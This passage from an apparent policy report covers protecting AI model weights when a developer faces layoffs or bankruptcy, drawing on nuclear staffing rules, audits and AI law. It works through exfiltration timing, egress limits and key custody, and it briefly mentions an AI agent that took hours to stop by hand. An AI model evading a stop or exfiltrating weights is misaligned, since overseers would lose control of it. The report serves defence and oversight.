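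The companies' safety frameworks contain few numbers that outsiders could use to judge whether discipline is declining. SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

A framework can set one threshold for how dangerous a model may become and another for how well the controls around it must work. The seven signs concern the second kind, which frameworks are especially unlikely to quantify. Only two frameworks scored above zero for numerical security thresholds, and one of them, Google DeepMind's, earned half marks for referring to RAND's security levels. None scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

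Some companies described their security much better than others. Amazon's description ran to nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards, while SaferAI gave xAI and Naver no marks for their security measures. The best description of how secure a model should be came from G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write. SaferAI scored what companies promised, so a high mark does not show that staff keep those promises.

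The Future of Life Institute found that even AI companies' more detailed safety frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts the frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical thresholds are usual. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It proposes a way to convert the wording of these thresholds into numerical minimums and lists the evidence an auditor would need to check each one.

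Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. A public count of broken alarms could help an attacker, and a poorly chosen threshold could encourage staff to focus on meeting it instead of improving security. The law may also discourage precision. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to remove every departing worker's access within 24 hours would be easier to prove than a broken promise to maintain "appropriate" access controls.

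## Measures that keep discipline when money or staff run short

Warning signs help only if someone can act on them. At the Texas City refinery, reviewers said twice that unit startups needed a second control-room operator, but managers were free to ignore them. Nuclear regulators have more power to stop staffing cuts. British nuclear inspectors gained that power in 1999, the same year they found that a large nuclear company had been misusing its own review procedure.

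### Britain's Licence Condition 36

British Energy, the operator, ran eight nuclear power stations and had been shrinking since before its privatisation in 1996. Inspectors audited it in spring 1999, and Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, later filed a copy of the audit with US regulators. The company already had a procedure for reviewing staff cuts, which inspectors had found generally acceptable in 1997 and 1998. Managers were supposed to train a replacement before someone left, but they had relaxed this to a promise of training with no deadline. In some cases they signed the approval after the person had gone.

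One of the company's two subsidiaries had never formally worked out the minimum skills it needed, and in several specialist subjects it depended on a single expert. It had cut staff because it expected less work, but the work had not fallen. Contractors, some of them employees it had recently let go, filled the gap, and the remaining staff had to supervise them. At both subsidiaries, some people worked a lot of overtime and did not report all of it. The inspectors saw no immediate threat to safety but told the company to stop cutting staff until it could show that its workload forecasts were reliable. They made 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

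In August 1999 the inspectorate added a new Condition 36 to every nuclear site licence, Nuclear Engineering International reported. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the current wording. An operator must keep enough money and staff to run its site safely. It must also control any change to its organisation that may affect safety, classify each change by its importance and justify it in writing. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, which can then resume only with ONR's consent.

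Inspectors judge a proposed cut against a "nuclear baseline", the British version of a staffing baseline. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, explains how to draw one up:

1. Appoint qualified people to run the process, and have the board oversee it.
2. List the activities that affect safety.
3. Decide which of them the company must be able to do or supervise itself.
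4. Draw an organisation chart that shows who is responsible for what.
5. Identify the posts needed.
6. Work out how many people and which skills those posts require, allowing for training, leave and sickness.
7. Compare this with the actual staff, looking for vacancies and for subjects that only one person understands.
8. Plan how to deal with each weakness.
9. Keep the record up to date and use it.

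According to the guide, the baseline should describe a fully capable organisation, which is more than the bare minimum for safe operation. A post left empty for more than about four weeks can also count as a change, so managers should not be able to avoid a review by failing to replace people. Condition 36 concerns nuclear safety, and ONR separately assesses whether operators have the people and skills to maintain security.

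### A 30% cut to a security team

Suppose an AI developer has 40 security staff and wants to cut 12. The figures are invented, but the procedure follows the British guide.

| Work | Baseline | After the cut | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering alarms | 11 | 8 | One person alone for 80 hours a week |
| Patching and repairs | 10 | 7 | Backlog grows |
| Access reviews and leavers | 5 | 4 | Slower removal of access during the layoffs |
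| Managing keys | 3 | 1 | Only one person understands the system |
| Insider threats | 4 | 3 | Fewer checks while more people have a grievance |
| Drills and reviews of new systems | 7 | 5 | Fewer drills |
| Total | 40 | 28 | |

The first row comes from step 6. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 336 hours a week. If each employee provides 32 hours a week after training, leave and sickness, the company needs 10.5 people, rounded up to 11. Eight people provide only 256 hours.

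Managers would first rate the cut by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, before counting any precautions. Large-scale downsizing of an important safety function falls in the top category and needs an independent assessment, a safety committee's endorsement, board-level approval and the regulator's agreement. Managers could not avoid these steps by making four cuts of three people, which the guide calls "salami slicing", because it tells them to assess the combined effect of related changes.

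They would then have to consider other ways to save the money, such as a smaller training run. For each post they still wanted to cut, they would list what could go wrong and what had to happen before the person left. For example, the company might have to shut down some systems before it lost three repair staff. It could make the cuts in stages separated by "hold points", at which the next group leaves only if repairs, alarms and drills are still on schedule. After the last departure it would update the baseline, and within about six months it would ask the remaining staff how their workload had changed.

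The company might plausibly cut six people instead of 12. It would keep all 11 people who answer alarms, since no precaution replaces a person on duty. It would also keep a second key manager and leave the access and insider-threat teams unchanged until the layoffs were over.

If each post costs $400,000 a year, delaying the full cut costs $400,000 a month, which a company close to bankruptcy may not have. The procedure also does little to control resignations, and the guide acknowledges that a review before someone leaves may be impossible when notice periods are short. Evidence that Condition 36 prevents accidents is hard to find, partly because serious nuclear accidents are rare. And 25 years after the British Energy audit, the industry's own guide reports that many reviews still take place after the change, because senior managers don't understand why the process matters.

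An AI developer could adopt all of these measures voluntarily, except for the regulator. Its board would have to refuse unsafe cuts. Relying on the board would not have protected Twitter, where Elon Musk was the only director.

### American staffing minimums and work-hour limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets some staffing numbers itself. According to NRC documents, its 1983 control room rule stems from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Federal regulations on eCFR require a site with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Filling those four posts around the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays. When the reactor is shut down, the site still needs one senior operator and one operator per shift.

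A fixed number of staff is easy to check and leaves managers little to argue about, but it doesn't guarantee that people are where they should be. In October 1993 the Byron plant in Illinois had no senior operator in its control room for about 22 minutes, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23*. The senior operator in charge had gone on a routine tour, and the stand-in had left to look into an equipment problem. The operators did not notice until a colleague called asking for a senior operator. Fixed numbers can also become outdated as technology changes. For some newer reactor designs, companies can propose their own staffing plans if they include a supporting analysis of how people will do the work, according to the eCFR.

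An AI developer could similarly require at least two people on duty who know how to stop a training run and have the authority to do so. A second person might have helped OpenAI in September 2026, when stopping an agent by hand took over two hours, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether too few staff caused the delay.

The NRC also limits working hours, so a company that is short of staff has to hire more people or do less work rather than rely on overtime. Operators, guards and some other workers may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. The operator at Texas City had been working 84 hours a week. The limits depend on honest time sheets, which British Energy did not have. A 2026 proposal would let plants use other ways of managing fatigue for up to 60 days when outside events force staff to stay on site, according to Pillsbury's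 *NRC fitness for duty requirements*.

Another American rule may suit AI developers better than a head count. A reactor owner needs the NRC's approval for any change that makes its security plan less effective, but can make other changes if it reports them within two months. The owner can therefore replace guards with better equipment, but someone has to judge whether the new arrangement is as good as the old one, and at Y-12 it was not.

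### Money set aside before a failure

A rule about staffing does not provide the money to pay staff. In September 2002, three years after the audit, British Energy nearly ran out of money and the government had to lend it some. Letting the company close was not realistic, because the grid operator had warned that without its stations in England and Wales, demand would exceed supply by 20% by January 2003, according to the National Audit Office (2006). The country also had too little capacity to receive the spent fuel, so the stations would have had to keep fuel in their reactors, and staff to look after it, for many years.

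British Energy had promised to pay for dismantling its nuclear stations. If the company failed, costs of several billion pounds could fall on taxpayers. The National Audit Office's *Risk management the nuclear liabilities of British Energy plc* found that officials had monitored this risk only lightly while the company appeared to be prospering. The causes of its decline were building up during those years.

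Owners of American nuclear reactors must arrange funding for dismantling them in advance, usually by paying into a trust that the company does not control, so managers cannot spend the money in a crisis. They report the balance to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least every two years. The trusts can still shrink when markets fall, which is also when companies are most likely to fail. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. An AI developer's fund should therefore avoid AI shares, which are likely to lose value when the developer itself is short of money.

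Such funds tie up money a company could use to avoid failing. This objection is serious for a reactor, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle, but weaker for an AI developer, because deleting files is cheap and a small team could protect them until they are deleted.

US nuclear licensees must also notify the NRC in writing immediately after they file for bankruptcy. Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.1690* reproduces the version of this rule for a new class of reactor licences. That version also requires a utility to submit financial information at least 75 days before it gives up its utility status and the security of regulated prices. Giving notice costs almost nothing, but notice after a filing can come too late, as it would have at FTX. An AI developer could usefully give notice earlier, for example when it has less than six months of cash left, though it would worry about frightening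 investors and staff.

Besides receiving notices, the NRC must give written consent before anyone can take over a reactor licence, even in an involuntary transfer, so creditors cannot simply sell a reactor to the highest bidder. FirstEnergy Solutions, whose reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania kept running through its bankruptcy from 2018 to 2020, needed that consent for its reorganisation. No regulator has similar power over model weights, so it was left to the bankruptcy court to decide who could have Character.AI's models.

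### What an AI wind-down plan would have to settle

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States made its largest banks write resolution plans, often called living wills. A bank has to explain how it could fail in an orderly way, including which services must continue, which staff and systems those services depend on, and how it would pay for them. Regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible, and in 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks.

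Resolution plans have a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022 and collapsed three months later, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The authorities then offered its employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Credit Suisse also had a plan, but in 2023 the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS instead of using it. Writing a plan can still expose problems, such as a system that only one person can operate, while there is time to fix them.

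An AI developer's wind-down plan would first have to establish who holds the keys that unlock the weights. At FTX, the rescue depended on employees who could have been the thieves. A developer could encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among three parties, such as the company, a specialist custodian and an independent trustee, so that any two of them could unlock the files. If one person holding part of the key resigned, the other parties could still unlock the weights, and that person could not unlock them alone. This protects only stored copies, because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it.

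The plan would also name the people who must stay and set aside money to pay them. In the example above, the company might need 16 of its 40 security staff until a sale: 11 to answer alarms, two to manage keys and three to handle access. Paying them one and a half times their normal salary for six months would cost $4.8 million. Character.AI was losing nearly twice that each month before it filed for bankruptcy. Staff may still leave if a rival offers more, as Disney did. The company would also have to fund the payments early, because US bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses for executives and lets courts reverse some payments made shortly before a filing.

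Finally, the plan would list every copy of the weights, including backups, test versions and copies held by cloud providers or licensees, and record what should happen to each. A buyer might receive one copy after proving that it could keep the weights secure, and an outside witness could confirm that the rest were deleted. If a copy is encrypted, destroying every part of its key has the same effect as deleting it, but doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted. The company may also have to keep some models and logs as evidence for lawsuits.

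Creditors are likely to resist deleting a failed developer's weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. A bankruptcy court will normally try to get a good price for them, and a company's private promise to delete its best model might not bind the court. A legal duty to delete it that applied before the company borrowed any money would be harder to set aside, and lenders could take it into account when they set their terms.

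### Designs that need less vigilance

Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces a small team's work, just as moving uranium into fewer buildings did in Russia. In the earlier example of a developer with 400 controls, 40 developed faults each month and three people could repair only 30. If those controls were spread evenly over 20 storage sites, closing five sites would reduce new faults to 30 a month, and the backlog would stop growing. But researchers may have to wait longer for access, and a fire or mistaken deletion does more harm when there are fewer backups. Someone also has to keep searching for new copies, because a convenient local copy takes only minutes to make.

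Under two-person approval, no employee can release the weights alone. Leonid Smirnov could steal uranium at Luch partly because he both weighed it and recorded the weight. But this control weakens quickly as a team shrinks. Six approvers can form 15 pairs, three can form three, and two can form only one. When one of the last two is on holiday, work stops unless someone makes an exception. Two tired colleagues may also approve each other's requests without reading them.

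A limit on outgoing data slows a thief down. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A small team is far more likely to notice a theft that lasts 18 days. Somebody still has to respond to alarms, maintain the limit and refuse requests to raise it. The limit cannot cover a company's total traffic, because a service that sends a billion 4-kilobyte replies a day sends out 4 terabytes, twice the size of the model. The developer therefore has to separate the machines that serve customers from those that store weights, and check that they stay separate.

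Software can also remove access automatically, either when the personnel department records a departure or when a permission reaches its end date. End dates are especially useful after layoffs because a permission still expires if the manager who should renew it has left. The main risk is locking out someone needed in an emergency, so the company should keep a sealed emergency account with an alarm that sounds whenever anyone uses it. Staff also have to keep accurate personnel records that include contractors, test the process with dummy accounts and change any shared keys separately.

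All four designs take skilled engineers time to build, and a company that has just laid off half its security team may not have enough of those engineers. The evidence that the designs would work during a shock is also indirect. It comes mostly from cases in which something similar was missing. OpenAI's automatic stop failed even though the company had plenty of money.

### Inspectors, auditors and employees who speak up

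A good outside inspector can notice when a control has lapsed and does not depend on the company for promotion. Every operating US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors who work for the NRC but are based at the plant, so they can see an open gate or a tired crew for themselves. Inspectors on site also need to believe they can order repairs, which the federal officials at Y-12 did not.

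The United States is now reducing this kind of oversight. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's strong safety record. Its staff had also proposed cutting direct security inspection hours by about 50%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will take over from the NRC in running the mock attacks that test plants' guards, while the NRC observes. Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* warns that the cuts could allow more self-policing.

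The NRC's argument is reasonable if inspectors were repeating work that found little. But inspection may be part of the reason for a good record, and the lapses at Y-12 happened while contractors were choosing the scenarios for testing their own security. The NRC has also proposed replacing detailed security rules with general performance goals. That could let plants adopt better methods, but inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a plant was meeting the goals.

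AI developers have no resident inspectors, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits by independent experts, who would see confidential records, interview staff and examine the company as a whole. The audits would cover the theft of models and user data as well as the models' behaviour. The paper describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier developers. It recommends the second, at which auditors would see more and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest.

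The proposal addresses one problem at Twitter, where a review could lapse many months before an assessor was due. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, and events such as a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Layoffs in a security team would be a sensible addition to those triggers. Software could also check continuously for changes to important settings.

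Audits are expensive, and a company short of money might cut them first. They also take up the time of the security staff who answer the auditors' questions. Twitter told its assessor that it did not have the resources for a visit. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, and research into other ways to pay auditors. A developer can also decline an audit unless a law or a customer requires one.

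Employees can often spot a lapse before any auditor does, as they did in most of the cases described earlier. California law now bars AI companies in the state from punishing employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

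Whistleblower protection costs little, but it covers only some staff and some dangers. An engineer who reports that nobody has reviewed access for six months might struggle to show that the lapse poses a specific danger of catastrophe, although the law also protects reports that the company has broken the law itself. Companies worry that disclosures could reveal secrets or expose weaknesses to attackers, which is a reason to direct disclosures to officials. Protection from dismissal is also worth less at a company that is about to lay everyone off.

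### Liability when the company cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit should encourage a company to protect its models, but the threat weakens as the company nears bankruptcy, because it can't lose more than it has. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Suppose a disaster causes $100 billion of damage and the company can pay $20 billion. Its rivals would share the other $80 billion according to how risky each was, so one with a 30% share would owe $24 billion. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

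Companies would then have a reason to watch one another and agree on safety standards. They might even help pay for a failing rival's security, or take over its weights, because a theft from that rival could cost them billions. Such help would be particularly useful in a funding crisis.

A company may take more risks if others pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else contributes. Friedman also argues that the public already bears this risk, and that rivals can do more about it than the public can.

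Other weaknesses matter more for security. Friedman suggests estimating each company's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A developer that stopped reviewing access would owe no more unless the formula also measured how well its controls were working. A crash would hurt all the companies at once, leaving the shared pool weakest when a bankruptcy was most likely. The scheme is also untested on AI and does nothing until a court finds someone liable. If thieves had copied a model years earlier without anyone noticing, victims of its misuse might never learn which developer it came from.

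### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
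| Security of weights | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework | Set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers, and meet it |
| Money and staff | No set amount | No set amount | Give those who manage serious risks adequate people, money and computing |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days for a serious security breach |
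| Wind-down plan | No | No | No |
| Notice of security staff cuts | No | No | No |

The European code comes closest to Condition 36 because it at least mentions resources. Under the code, a company should also reassess its safety framework if it has reason to believe it can no longer follow the framework. Losing 30% of the security team could be such a reason, although the code does not mention layoffs. The code does not require a staffing baseline or let a regulator halt a cut.

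Companies that sign the code also promise to keep protecting a model's weights until they have securely deleted them or made them public. This promise would matter in a bankruptcy, but the code does not specify who will pay for the protection after the money runs out.

California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose how strong the protection should be. It requires them to report a theft of weights, even those of their best model, only if the theft results in death or injury.

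The federal WARN Act usually requires companies with at least 100 employees to give workers and state officials 60 days' notice of a large layoff. But the officials who receive the notice are labour officials, who don't check for security controls that no longer have anyone responsible for them, and a cut of 12 security staff would usually be too small to require notice.

A funding shock could also exempt a developer from parts of the state laws. In California, most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, and New York uses a similar threshold. A developer whose revenue fell below that level would no longer have to publish or follow a security framework the next year, even though it would still have the same weights to protect.
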